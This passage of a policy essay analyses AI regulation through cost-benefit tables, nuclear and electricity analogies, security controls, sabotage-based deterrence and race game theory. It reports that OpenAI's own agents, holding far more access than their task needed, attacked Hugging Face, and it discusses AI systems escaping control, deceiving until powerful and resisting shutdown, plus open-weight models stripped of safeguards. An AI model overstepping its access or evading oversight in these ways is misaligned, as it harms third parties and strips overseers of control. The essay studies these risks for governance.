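How demanding that requirement is depends on how much risk there is to remove. The table shows three risk estimates, each spread evenly over the years it covers.

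| Estimate of extinction risk | Average risk per year | Share of it that a $300 billion rule must remove | Share that a $3 billion rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% in ten years | 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament: 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | More than all of it | 1.8% |

On Hubinger's estimate, the expensive rule is worth having even if it barely works, whereas on the superforecasters' estimate even a perfectly effective rule isn't worth the cost. The dispute over probabilities therefore matters a great deal for expensive rules but much less for cheap ones, because a $3 billion rule would justify its cost in every row by removing only a small part of the risk. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that would help across a wide range of estimates.

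Spreading the risk evenly is a simplification. If the superforecasters' entire 0.38 percent risk fell within one decade, an expensive rule limited to that decade would have to remove 23 percent of it. The calculation also counts only lives in the United States. Counting all eight billion people would lower the threshold from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 270,000. The $300 billion also has to include the cost of delay.

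Break-even analysis can't show that a rule reduces risk by the required amount. Officials planning airport security can at least consider which past attacks a new rule would have stopped. There are no past extinctions from AI to examine, so a rule that raised the yearly risk by 1 in 11,000 would look just as successful as one that lowered it by the same amount.

The method also doesn't favour one kind of rule. A fee, a required safety test and a full set of security controls all need the same expected benefit to be justified if they cost the same. Narayanan and Kapoor recount with some astonishment that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, once called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. A 15 percent chance would justify enormous spending in any of these calculations. Yet according to *‘AI extinction’ is the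 new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), Khan stressed in September 2026 that law enforcers can already charge companies over dangerous products, and that new rules should come alongside those powers.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

Some legal scholars think catastrophes need a separate rule when nobody can estimate their probability credibly. The broadest version of the precautionary principle would stop any activity that might do serious harm until someone shows it is safe. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who later ran the White House's regulatory review office, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version forbids everything, including regulation, because rules can also do serious harm. He defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. If officials can't assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, they may reasonably choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long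 as they consider the precaution's costs and the new dangers it creates.

This principle seems to favour caution about AI, since few outcomes are worse than extinction. But opponents of controls can argue that if the United States holds back, a less careful country could build the same system and everyone could die anyway. If both options could end in extinction, the principle gives no reason to prefer either. It also gives a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe the same weight as a one-in-ten catastrophe. Officials would first have to decide which catastrophes are credible, which requires at least a rough idea of their probabilities.

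Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, stayed closer to cost-benefit analysis in *Catastrophe* (2004), which included superintelligent machines among its dangers. He suggested working backwards from spending to risk, by dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. A country that spends $1 billion a year to prevent a $3.4 quadrillion loss is acting as if the money removes a yearly risk of about 1 in 3.4 million. If its officials believe the same money could remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, they should be willing to spend more. This method shows the risk implied by a government's spending, even when it spends nothing, but not the true risk.

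Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because they are asking to limit other people's freedom. Ordinary regulation also places the burden there. According to Gulf News, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants a licensing regime for AI like those for aviation and medicine. Such a regime would move much of the burden to the developer.

Developers' access to evidence is a good reason to shift at least some of the burden of proof onto them. They have the models, the test results and the records of what went wrong, and outsiders may see very little of this. Critics who have to prove the danger using only what companies publish will nearly always fail, even if the danger is real. But developers can't prove that a model will never contribute to extinction, any more than an airline can prove that none of its planes will ever crash, so requiring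 complete proof would amount to a ban.

The evidence a policy requires could instead depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A requirement to show test results to an outside evaluator is cheap and easy to repeal, so a 0.38 percent estimate and a few worrying incidents may be enough to justify it. A rule that costs $300 billion a year needs much better evidence, both that the danger is closer to Hubinger's estimate than to the superforecasters' and that the rule would reduce it.

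## Is advanced AI more like nuclear material or like electricity?

Whether governments should license AI developers as they license uranium enrichers depends partly on what kind of technology AI is. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026), people have compared AI with electricity, the industrial revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but the nuclear comparison has prevailed. The main alternative is to treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use throughout the economy and that changes how they make other things. Amodei has used both comparisons, likening AI's effect on policy to the effects of nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution.

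The choice of comparison matters because people tend to adopt a whole policy based on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it insane that a government would let a start-up build superintelligence: "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." Anyone who fully accepts the nuclear comparison has to explain why private companies should build AI at all, a question the journalist Derek Thompson has put to the industry.

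### Five features

Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. It suits strict control because a bomb needs kilograms of it, only an industrial plant can make it, and few people have a good reason to hold any. AI fits this description at some stages but not others.

| | Fissile material | Training a frontier model | A finished model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
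| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Huge numbers of advanced chips, and the power to run them | Only enough chips to run the model |
| Copying | Impossible; each kilogram has to be made | Each run costs money and months | As easy as copying a file |
| Legitimate users | Power companies, laboratories, a few militaries | Perhaps 5 to 10 companies | Potentially anyone |
| Visibility of a violation | Missing material shows up in the accounts | The site is easy to see, but not what it computes | A thief leaves the original in place |
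| Where the danger lies | Mostly in the material | In the system, if it escapes control | In the use, or in the system if it escapes control |

The last row is the hardest to settle. A persuasive email written by a model could be used for marketing or for stealing passwords, and the model can't detect which, so the danger from misuse lies largely in what people do with the output, as with electricity. But if an AI system might act against everyone's wishes, the system itself is dangerous whatever its owner intends, which makes it more like plutonium.

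### Few suppliers, large sites

The best argument for the nuclear comparison is that the supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the chip supply chain with the dual-use goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that restrict exports of goods useful for making nuclear weapons. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips have only 1 to 3. Nvidia dominates chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips, and TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The critical companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of friendly governments could run the controls themselves.

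The count of suppliers makes AI look slightly more like nuclear material than it is, because it compares the narrowest points in chip production with nuclear equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses, rather than with enriched uranium. Having few suppliers also makes a rule easier to enforce without showing that the rule is needed. Still, chip production is concentrated at these points, and rivals have failed to change that despite high profits and many attempts.

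Training sites are hard to hide as well. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, released in 2023. It would need tens of millions of today's leading chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. No start-up or university could afford that. A register of advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies. Hoarding chips to evade later controls wouldn't help for long, because each generation is soon out of date.

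An inspector who finds the building still has to learn what the chips inside are doing, since the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Belfield mentions a partial remedy in which the inspector sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an unreported training run, but the test can only show whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing.

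Belfield's scheme depends on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute in one place. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less attractive if developers could spread training over many small sites, or if better methods made huge runs unnecessary.

### What uranium has and compute lacks

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes the comparison with nuclear material. Nuclear controls work as an export cartel, whose members supply other countries with material for power stations but deny it to those seeking bombs. This succeeds only if nobody can get the material elsewhere. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China. Chinese firms also have a strong incentive to learn to make their own.

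AI also differs from nuclear material because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as methods improve, while a bomb needs roughly as much plutonium as it did decades ago. Belfield treats 10^26 operations as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny. If better methods halved the compute required every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, less than a sixth of what GPT-4 used. Controlling chips can therefore affect who reaches the frontier first, but it is a poor way to keep any particular ability rare for long. The value of such controls depends on what people do with the delay.

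AI Frontiers adds that nuclear weapons are close to all-or-nothing. Even one crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, which a crude AI model does not. AI also has far more uses. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, so strict nuclear rules disrupt relatively little, whereas rules on AI could slow down hospitals, banks and schools. The article concedes that superintelligence might be all-or-nothing if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

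It recommends the FDA as one of the better models for regulating AI, so someone can reject the nuclear comparison and still want prior approval.

Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI and nuclear technology are more different than alike, though both need finite physical inputs. It recommends prioritising norms of responsible behaviour over attempts to lock down development. Countries could also share safety technology, as the Americans and Soviets shared ways of restricting access to nuclear weapons.

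### Industrialisation, and the bomb it produced

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, prefers to compare AI with industrialisation. He wrote in March 2026, after the Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Patel argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI has thousands of uses. He reasons that if a technology's importance entitled the state to take it over, governments could have seized any factory during the industrial revolution. Industrialisation also led to aerial bombing and chemical weapons, and free societies responded by banning or regulating those particular uses. Patel would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and outlaw government abuse of it. He fears that officials would stretch terms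 like "catastrophic risk" to punish any model they disliked.

But the industrial comparison partly undermines his argument. His list of things industry made possible included nuclear weapons. Governments control uranium as well as forbidding people to detonate the weapons, because a ban on use alone would come too late. Industrial society has light rules for nearly everything and very strict rules for a few products, and the dispute about AI is over whether any AI products need very strict rules too.

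Patel also accepts that his argument would fail if only one entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and might use them to take over the world. In that case he wouldn't want a private company in charge. He expects many competitors instead. Later in 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told him that two labs would soon control most of the world's compute. Two labs are still competitors, but that is much closer to a single entity than the argument assumes.

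### What the nuclear comparison hides

In the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons points out that the heads of AI companies also make individual decisions that could eventually harm millions of people, by releasing models that somebody later uses for a bad purpose. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to selling a powerful capability to the public for anyone to use and improve, so on this point the comparison makes AI look easier to control than it is. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats, and the case for that doesn't depend on AI being like a bomb.

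CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* objects to picturing the threat from AI as a sudden attack, because that image encourages the kind of all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a closer comparison. By contrast, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, finds nuclear weapons a better guide to AI than electrification, because AI and nuclear weapons both bring risks to the whole system and both arrived before institutions were ready.

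A comparison can be useful even where the two things differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many didn't rely on the two being alike. Some used nuclear history to work out which policies would fail for AI. Inspectors can't count model weights as they count fuel rods, for instance. But no precedent matches AI on all the features that matter for governing it, and *Analysis of key AI analogies* counts more than fifty of those features.

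### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the fullest case for the electricity side. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025. It is by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who distrust estimates of extinction risk. They use "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They consider this the most likely outcome, but not a certain one.

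They first argue that AI will change society over decades. A new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Electric motors did little for factories for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

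The process is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn through crashes.

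Narayanan and Kapoor attribute some of this slowness to regulators. They cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices, and note that the self-driving company Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. So the ordinary treatment they favour includes requiring permission in advance for some uses of AI, but they oppose requiring permission to build or share a general model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that a capable AI system need not become powerful. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, probably without limit. Many safety researchers assume that a capable system will become powerful, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit what it can access. Engineers already know how to give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when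 something crosses a preset limit. Stock exchanges adopted such breakers after the crash of May 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part.

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations would catch a system with dangerous goals early, because nobody hands important decisions to software that has failed at small ones. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, and its owner would switch it off and redesign it. A system that behaved well until it had gained power would be harder to catch, but they treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, before more measurements showed that it almost certainly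 would not.

Some argue that nuclear power is a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but didn't race to build unsafe power stations, because the people living nearby would suffer most from an accident. The comparison fits faulty hospital software, which mostly harms the hospital's own patients. It is less convincing for an AI agent connected to the internet, which can do damage anywhere.

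### Resilience instead of restriction

The essay's main advice to governments is to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. This means email filters, safer browsers and staff training for phishing, and screening orders for dangerous materials for biological weapons. Other measures include early warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory accident reporting. These would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

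Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with "nonproliferation", their word for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights. They object that the knowledge is already widespread and that training gets cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher each year. Restriction would also leave everyone relying on a few models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread quickly because so many machines ran Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could likewise be exploited in every product built on it.

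They acknowledge that no compromise removes the conflict over open models. These models spread the means of defence more widely if AI is a normal technology, but might release something uncontrollable if it isn't. They consider nonproliferation an appealing option if future AI is a superintelligence, and "possibly even a necessary one". They advise governments to promote open models cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

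### The thesis in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), Derek Thompson asked whether AI was a normal technology. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that its effects on work were normal, since American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent and jobs that had seemed vulnerable were still growing. But he thought AI's dangers were abnormal because its abilities surprise even its developers, and that this justified "extraordinary" regulation.

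The Knight First Amendment Institute's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker needn't wait for a large organisation to change its habits. Safety then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Its example is fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it vast numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders. The paper says AI might still help attackers more, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

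They also define a rule as more "extraordinary" if it acts on harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this test, they consider chip export controls modest and voluntary testing before release milder than most proposals. They object that any such limit works for a few months at most before open-weight models catch up, and that supporters seldom say where restriction would stop.

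Delaying a new model by a few months could be worthwhile if defenders used the time. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government has done little about resilience, because it requires Congress to spend money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local bodies to act. A restriction needs only an order from the president. This weakens their case, because they compare restriction as it would work in practice with an ideal version of resilience. A hospital with unpatched software may be safer if the newest model comes out later.

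The attack on Hugging Face two months after their reply is consistent with parts of the thesis but weakens others. People caught the agents, and OpenAI later paused training and tightened its controls, much as the owner of the paperclip robot would. But according to the 2025 essay, AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it, not developing it. In this case a developer's own agents did the damage, and no customer had to adopt anything first. The agents also had access to far more than their task required, so one of the richest AI companies in the world had not taken a basic precaution that the essay relies on.

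AI research is the other area where slow adoption offers little protection, because a lab that uses AI to build better AI doesn't have to retrain another industry's workforce or persuade a regulator. The essay predicted that this work would be automated gradually, and so far that may be right. But Amodei called for a slowdown out of fear that the automation was outpacing safety work.

Reliability is a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis than difficult mathematics, because they never denied that AI would pass hard tests. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that in February 2026 they and others proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, since reliability has lagged. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), which they wrote with the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, who expect much faster change, predicts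 that AI will do as well as it can on existing benchmarks by 2028, but will still fail at some routine tasks and remain unsuitable for work that demands very high assurance until at least 2029. Given AI's recent results in mathematics, the first prediction looks likely to hold. If the second proves wrong, the electricity comparison will be much harder to defend.

### A split answer

The same joint statement treats AI as a mostly normal tool until "strong" artificial general intelligence arrives, roughly a system that can do whatever people can. Patel and AI Frontiers make similar exceptions for an insurmountable lead and for superintelligence. So people who disagree about what AI will become could agree to treat nearly all of it like electricity and a small part of it like uranium. Electricity is already regulated this way, with licences required to run nuclear power stations but not to use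 the power they generate.

The part of AI that needs special treatment could be very small. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. A rule confined to the largest training runs would apply to a few companies once or twice a year, and would not affect a hospital using last year's model to sort its appointments.

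The difficulty is deciding what to control. Patel would control destructive uses, which leaves ordinary users alone but can't stop a system that does harm before anyone uses it. Belfield would control training above a set amount of compute, which officials can check before training begins. But that limit misses dangerous models that need less compute because of better methods, and it catches large models that are harmless. Controls based on what a model can do would make the most sense, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. Regulators can use such controls for release, but they would still need the cruder compute limit for training.

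The threshold for controls also has to rise over time. A model at the frontier this year will be cheap to reproduce within a few years, so a fixed threshold would gradually bring thousands of small firms under rules written for five or ten companies. Raising it each year keeps the regulated group small, but also lifts controls on abilities that officials considered too dangerous the year before. That is justified only if defences have improved in the meantime, so the split answer needs the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor call for and that governments have been slow to fund.

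## Which dangers would security controls reduce, and which might they increase?

Most security controls work by keeping a technology away from people who might abuse it. This makes sense for plutonium, which can't act on its own. It also makes sense for AI misuse, because a criminal who can't get the best model has to use a weaker one. But denying a model to others doesn't by itself reduce the danger from a system that its own developer can't control. Armed guards around OpenAI's offices wouldn't have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were OpenAI's own. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

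In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne contrasts nuclear weapons with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. A nuclear weapon is an instrument that can't copy itself, improve itself or resist being shut down, but Browne expects superintelligence to be able to do all three.

Controls also affect theft and racing. Theft can give a dangerous model to someone with worse intentions or fewer precautions. Racing means companies or countries cut back on safety work for fear of falling behind.

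### Keeping AI from other people

Export limits on advanced AI chips force the countries they target to train smaller models, or to train them later. The limits do little about ordinary criminals, who can pay for access to a finished model or download an open one. They may also give the targeted countries more reason to steal models they can't train themselves.

The effect of security controls on racing depends on how the leading country uses its lead. If American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and making the next model safe would take an extra six months, they could do the work and still finish first. But if two American companies are only a month apart, neither can spend the six months without losing to the other. Export limits lengthen the lead over China but don't change the race between American companies, and they also give China a reason to hurry.

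Protecting model weights is the most direct defence against theft. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or paying to train it. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. That is probably enough to stop ordinary criminals but not a capable foreign government. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had admitted this weakness in its August risk report and said that no leading developer had reached the level required.

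Companies could improve their security by isolating their systems from outside networks, checking their suppliers and giving fewer employees access to the model weights. These measures would slow their work, so a company that adopted them alone would fall behind its rivals. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs should "be required to do a lot more". Jason Ross Arnold has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, yet in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) he wants labs to guard their models as military assets. He warns that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months.

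Isolating an AI company's network helps prevent loss of control, unlike other measures that deny AI to others. A network that a spy can't enter is also harder for an AI agent to leave. Without a route to the internet, OpenAI's agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face. This protection lasts only until the company connects the model to customers, and a very capable system might find a way out or persuade someone to help it.

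A developer can sell a model while restricting its most dangerous abilities to vetted users. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricted access also makes it harder for a rival to train a copy on the model's answers. Leahy and Alfour, who write for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, say in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that China has copied American models this way.

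Vetting customers achieves little once a similar model has open weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss for malicious uses before releasing it in 2025, and that people have since made hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed. Vetting customers also doesn't affect what a model does inside the company that built it.

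If developers stop publishing how they train their models, they can slow rivals down, although employees take what they know with them when they change jobs. Leahy and Alfour complain that AI companies publish important techniques and lose staff to Chinese firms, when a maker of fighter jets would never be allowed to let its designs out this way. But papers that help a rival build a model also help outsiders find its flaws, so secrecy about methods could easily make loss of control more likely.

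### Deciding what anyone may build

Prior approval of training restricts the developer itself, because officials can refuse a training run or attach conditions, such as isolated computers and outside monitors, before the system exists. If every company in a country needs the same approval, none falls behind its domestic rivals by waiting, though foreign companies might catch up. The approval would also have to cover how a company uses its own models, because a rule that applied only to release would miss accidents like the July attack. The requirement's effect on the risk of losing control depends on whether officials can recognise a dangerous plan, which Weil doubts.

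International limits on training extend the same idea to other countries. Governments agree to cap how large or dangerous training runs can be, and inspect one another's data centres. A limit that everyone obeyed would reduce both loss of control and racing between countries. It would do little to prevent misuse of existing models.

State ownership means a government takes over the leading labs or builds its own. It would end the race between domestic companies, and a government can probably guard a lab better than a start-up can. But the AI system would have the same flaws whoever owned it, and the officials judging its safety would work for the government that wanted it built.

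| Control | Misuse | Theft | Loss of control | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export limits | Slow hostile states, not criminals | May make theft more attractive | No direct effect | Lengthen the leader's lead but may spur the rival |
| Protection of weights | Keeps safeguards in place | Strongest defence | Helps if it isolates the model | Preserves a lead that could pay for safety work |
| Vetted users | Helps until open models catch up | Makes copying from answers harder | No effect inside the company | Little effect |
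| Secrecy about methods | Helps a little | Helps until staff leave | Probably makes it worse | Slows rivals but makes them suspicious |
| Prior approval | Helps if it covers release | Helps if it requires good security | Helps if officials can judge the danger | Eases it at home, not abroad |
| International limits | Little effect on existing models | Little effect | Help if countries comply | Ease it between countries |
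| State ownership | Helps if the state restricts use | Helps | Could go either way | Ends it at home but may worsen it abroad |

The value of a set of controls therefore depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose the total extinction risk is 1 percent, with 0.2 percentage points from misuse and 0.8 from loss of control. Controls that halved the risk from misuse would remove 0.1 points. If the same controls raised the risk from loss of control by an eighth, through haste or lost scrutiny, they would add 0.1 points, cancelling the benefit. If the two shares were reversed, the controls would remove 0.4 points and add only 0.025. Nobody knows the real shares, but people who mainly fear an engineered pandemic have much stronger reasons to want security controls than those who mainly fear losing control of an AI system.

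### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known attempt to build a whole security policy around advanced AI, combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

The nonproliferation part of the paper's strategy uses controls on chips, weights and access to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. It doesn't aim for security strong enough to shut out a superpower, which the paper describes as implausible. The competitiveness part aims to keep the United States economically and militarily strong, partly by making more AI chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan. Neither part does much about a system that escapes its developer, and the paper treats loss of control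 as a separate danger.

Deterrence is the most original part of the strategy. It starts from the possibility that superintelligence would let one country overpower all the others, even those with nuclear weapons. A rival that saw this coming would try to prevent it. It could spy on the leading country's project, secretly spoil a training run, attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. If every country knows that others can do this to its project, none has much hope of winning by suddenly racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

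Unlike export limits or vetting, sabotage acts directly on a developer that is taking too great a risk. The clearest proposed trigger is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A country might fear that a rival could gain an enormous lead this way or lose control of the result, and either fear would justify threatening sabotage.

But the strategy works only if the leading labs stay somewhat vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) want countries to avoid protecting their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This conflicts with Arnold's demand for military-grade security. Labs could in theory be secure against criminals while remaining open to sabotage by governments, but a foreign agent with enough access to spoil a training run can often steal the model's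 weights too.

Critics also doubt that the threats would work. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals can't reliably see how close each other's projects are to success. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis examines what the scheme would need to deter anyone. One of his worries is that recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years. They add that a threat can work without an exact trigger, and point out that nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

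The hardest objection to answer comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) at RAND, who point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still slow the project, because the country would have to spend money on defences, and would push it towards less dangerous methods. This is reasonable, but it describes a delay. To stop a determined country, the threat would have to include something worse than losing the project, such as war, which would make a mistaken attack far more dangerous.

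Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without their strategy. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage anyway, but announcing the threats wouldn't necessarily make things calmer, particularly if each side is guessing about the other's progress. Two of the three RAND critics, Mazarr and Mueller, have proposed ways to reduce the fear. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly calls for the United States to be resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough. A country has less reason to race or strike first if it expects to survive coming second.

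### How a state project could speed up the race

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the reasons for starting a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. They accept the assumptions of those who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, and work out what follows. They don't try to show that superintelligence is near or would be uncontrollable.

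Better security would make theft from an American AI project less likely but war more likely, because China would regard the project as a threat to its existence. If Chinese spies could get in, China would keep up and the United States would gain no advantage. If they couldn't, China would have a reason to attack before the project succeeded.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not try to stop a US project to build superintelligence. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but its enormous data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a very close race, with no time for safety.

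The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A country could gain a decisive advantage only through a sudden leap in AI, because others could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap would also leave the least time to test whether methods of control still work. Failure would be more serious too, because a system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones.

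The argument is strongest against a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. It is weaker against a government that takes over the labs to guard them better or slow them down, since a single national lab has no domestic competitor to beat. But China couldn't easily tell a cautious secret project from a reckless one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American crash programme might start such a race.

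### Is restraint rational?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Suppose each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Read in the usual order, the table in their paper swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument needs them this way round.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected scores are

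holding back: 10p

racing: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better when p is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Each country therefore needs only modest confidence that the other is complying, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections needn't be perfect.

The result depends heavily on the scores, which are only illustrative. If a government considers being left behind a disaster and scores it −50 instead of 0, it needs to be about 86 percent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. If it scores winning alone at 12, higher than joint restraint, it should race even when it is certain that the rival won't, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that believe they could control superintelligence will tend to score winning alone at 12, and those that doubt it will tend to score it at 2.

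Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a self-interested United States would race to build superintelligence. It believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so racing looks less risky. If an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, the United States would hold back instead.

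In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (September 2026), Kluth compares the current race to a prisoner's dilemma and to chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He hopes that the United States and China will switch to a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. He notes that these games have only human players. If AI systems begin to act on their own aims, an agreement between Washington and Beijing won't bind them.

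### Power in few hands

An American superintelligence project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy at home, because a government that could overpower every foreign army could also overpower its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence, whether officials or company managers, would find it much easier to carry out a coup. A race to build one increases this risk because the work happens quickly and in secret, which gives voters and courts little chance to set limits.

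Milder controls concentrate power too. Licences reduce the number of developers, and a list of vetted customers lets officials decide which companies and universities get the best tools. If the criteria are secret, an official could leave a critic off the list without giving a reason.

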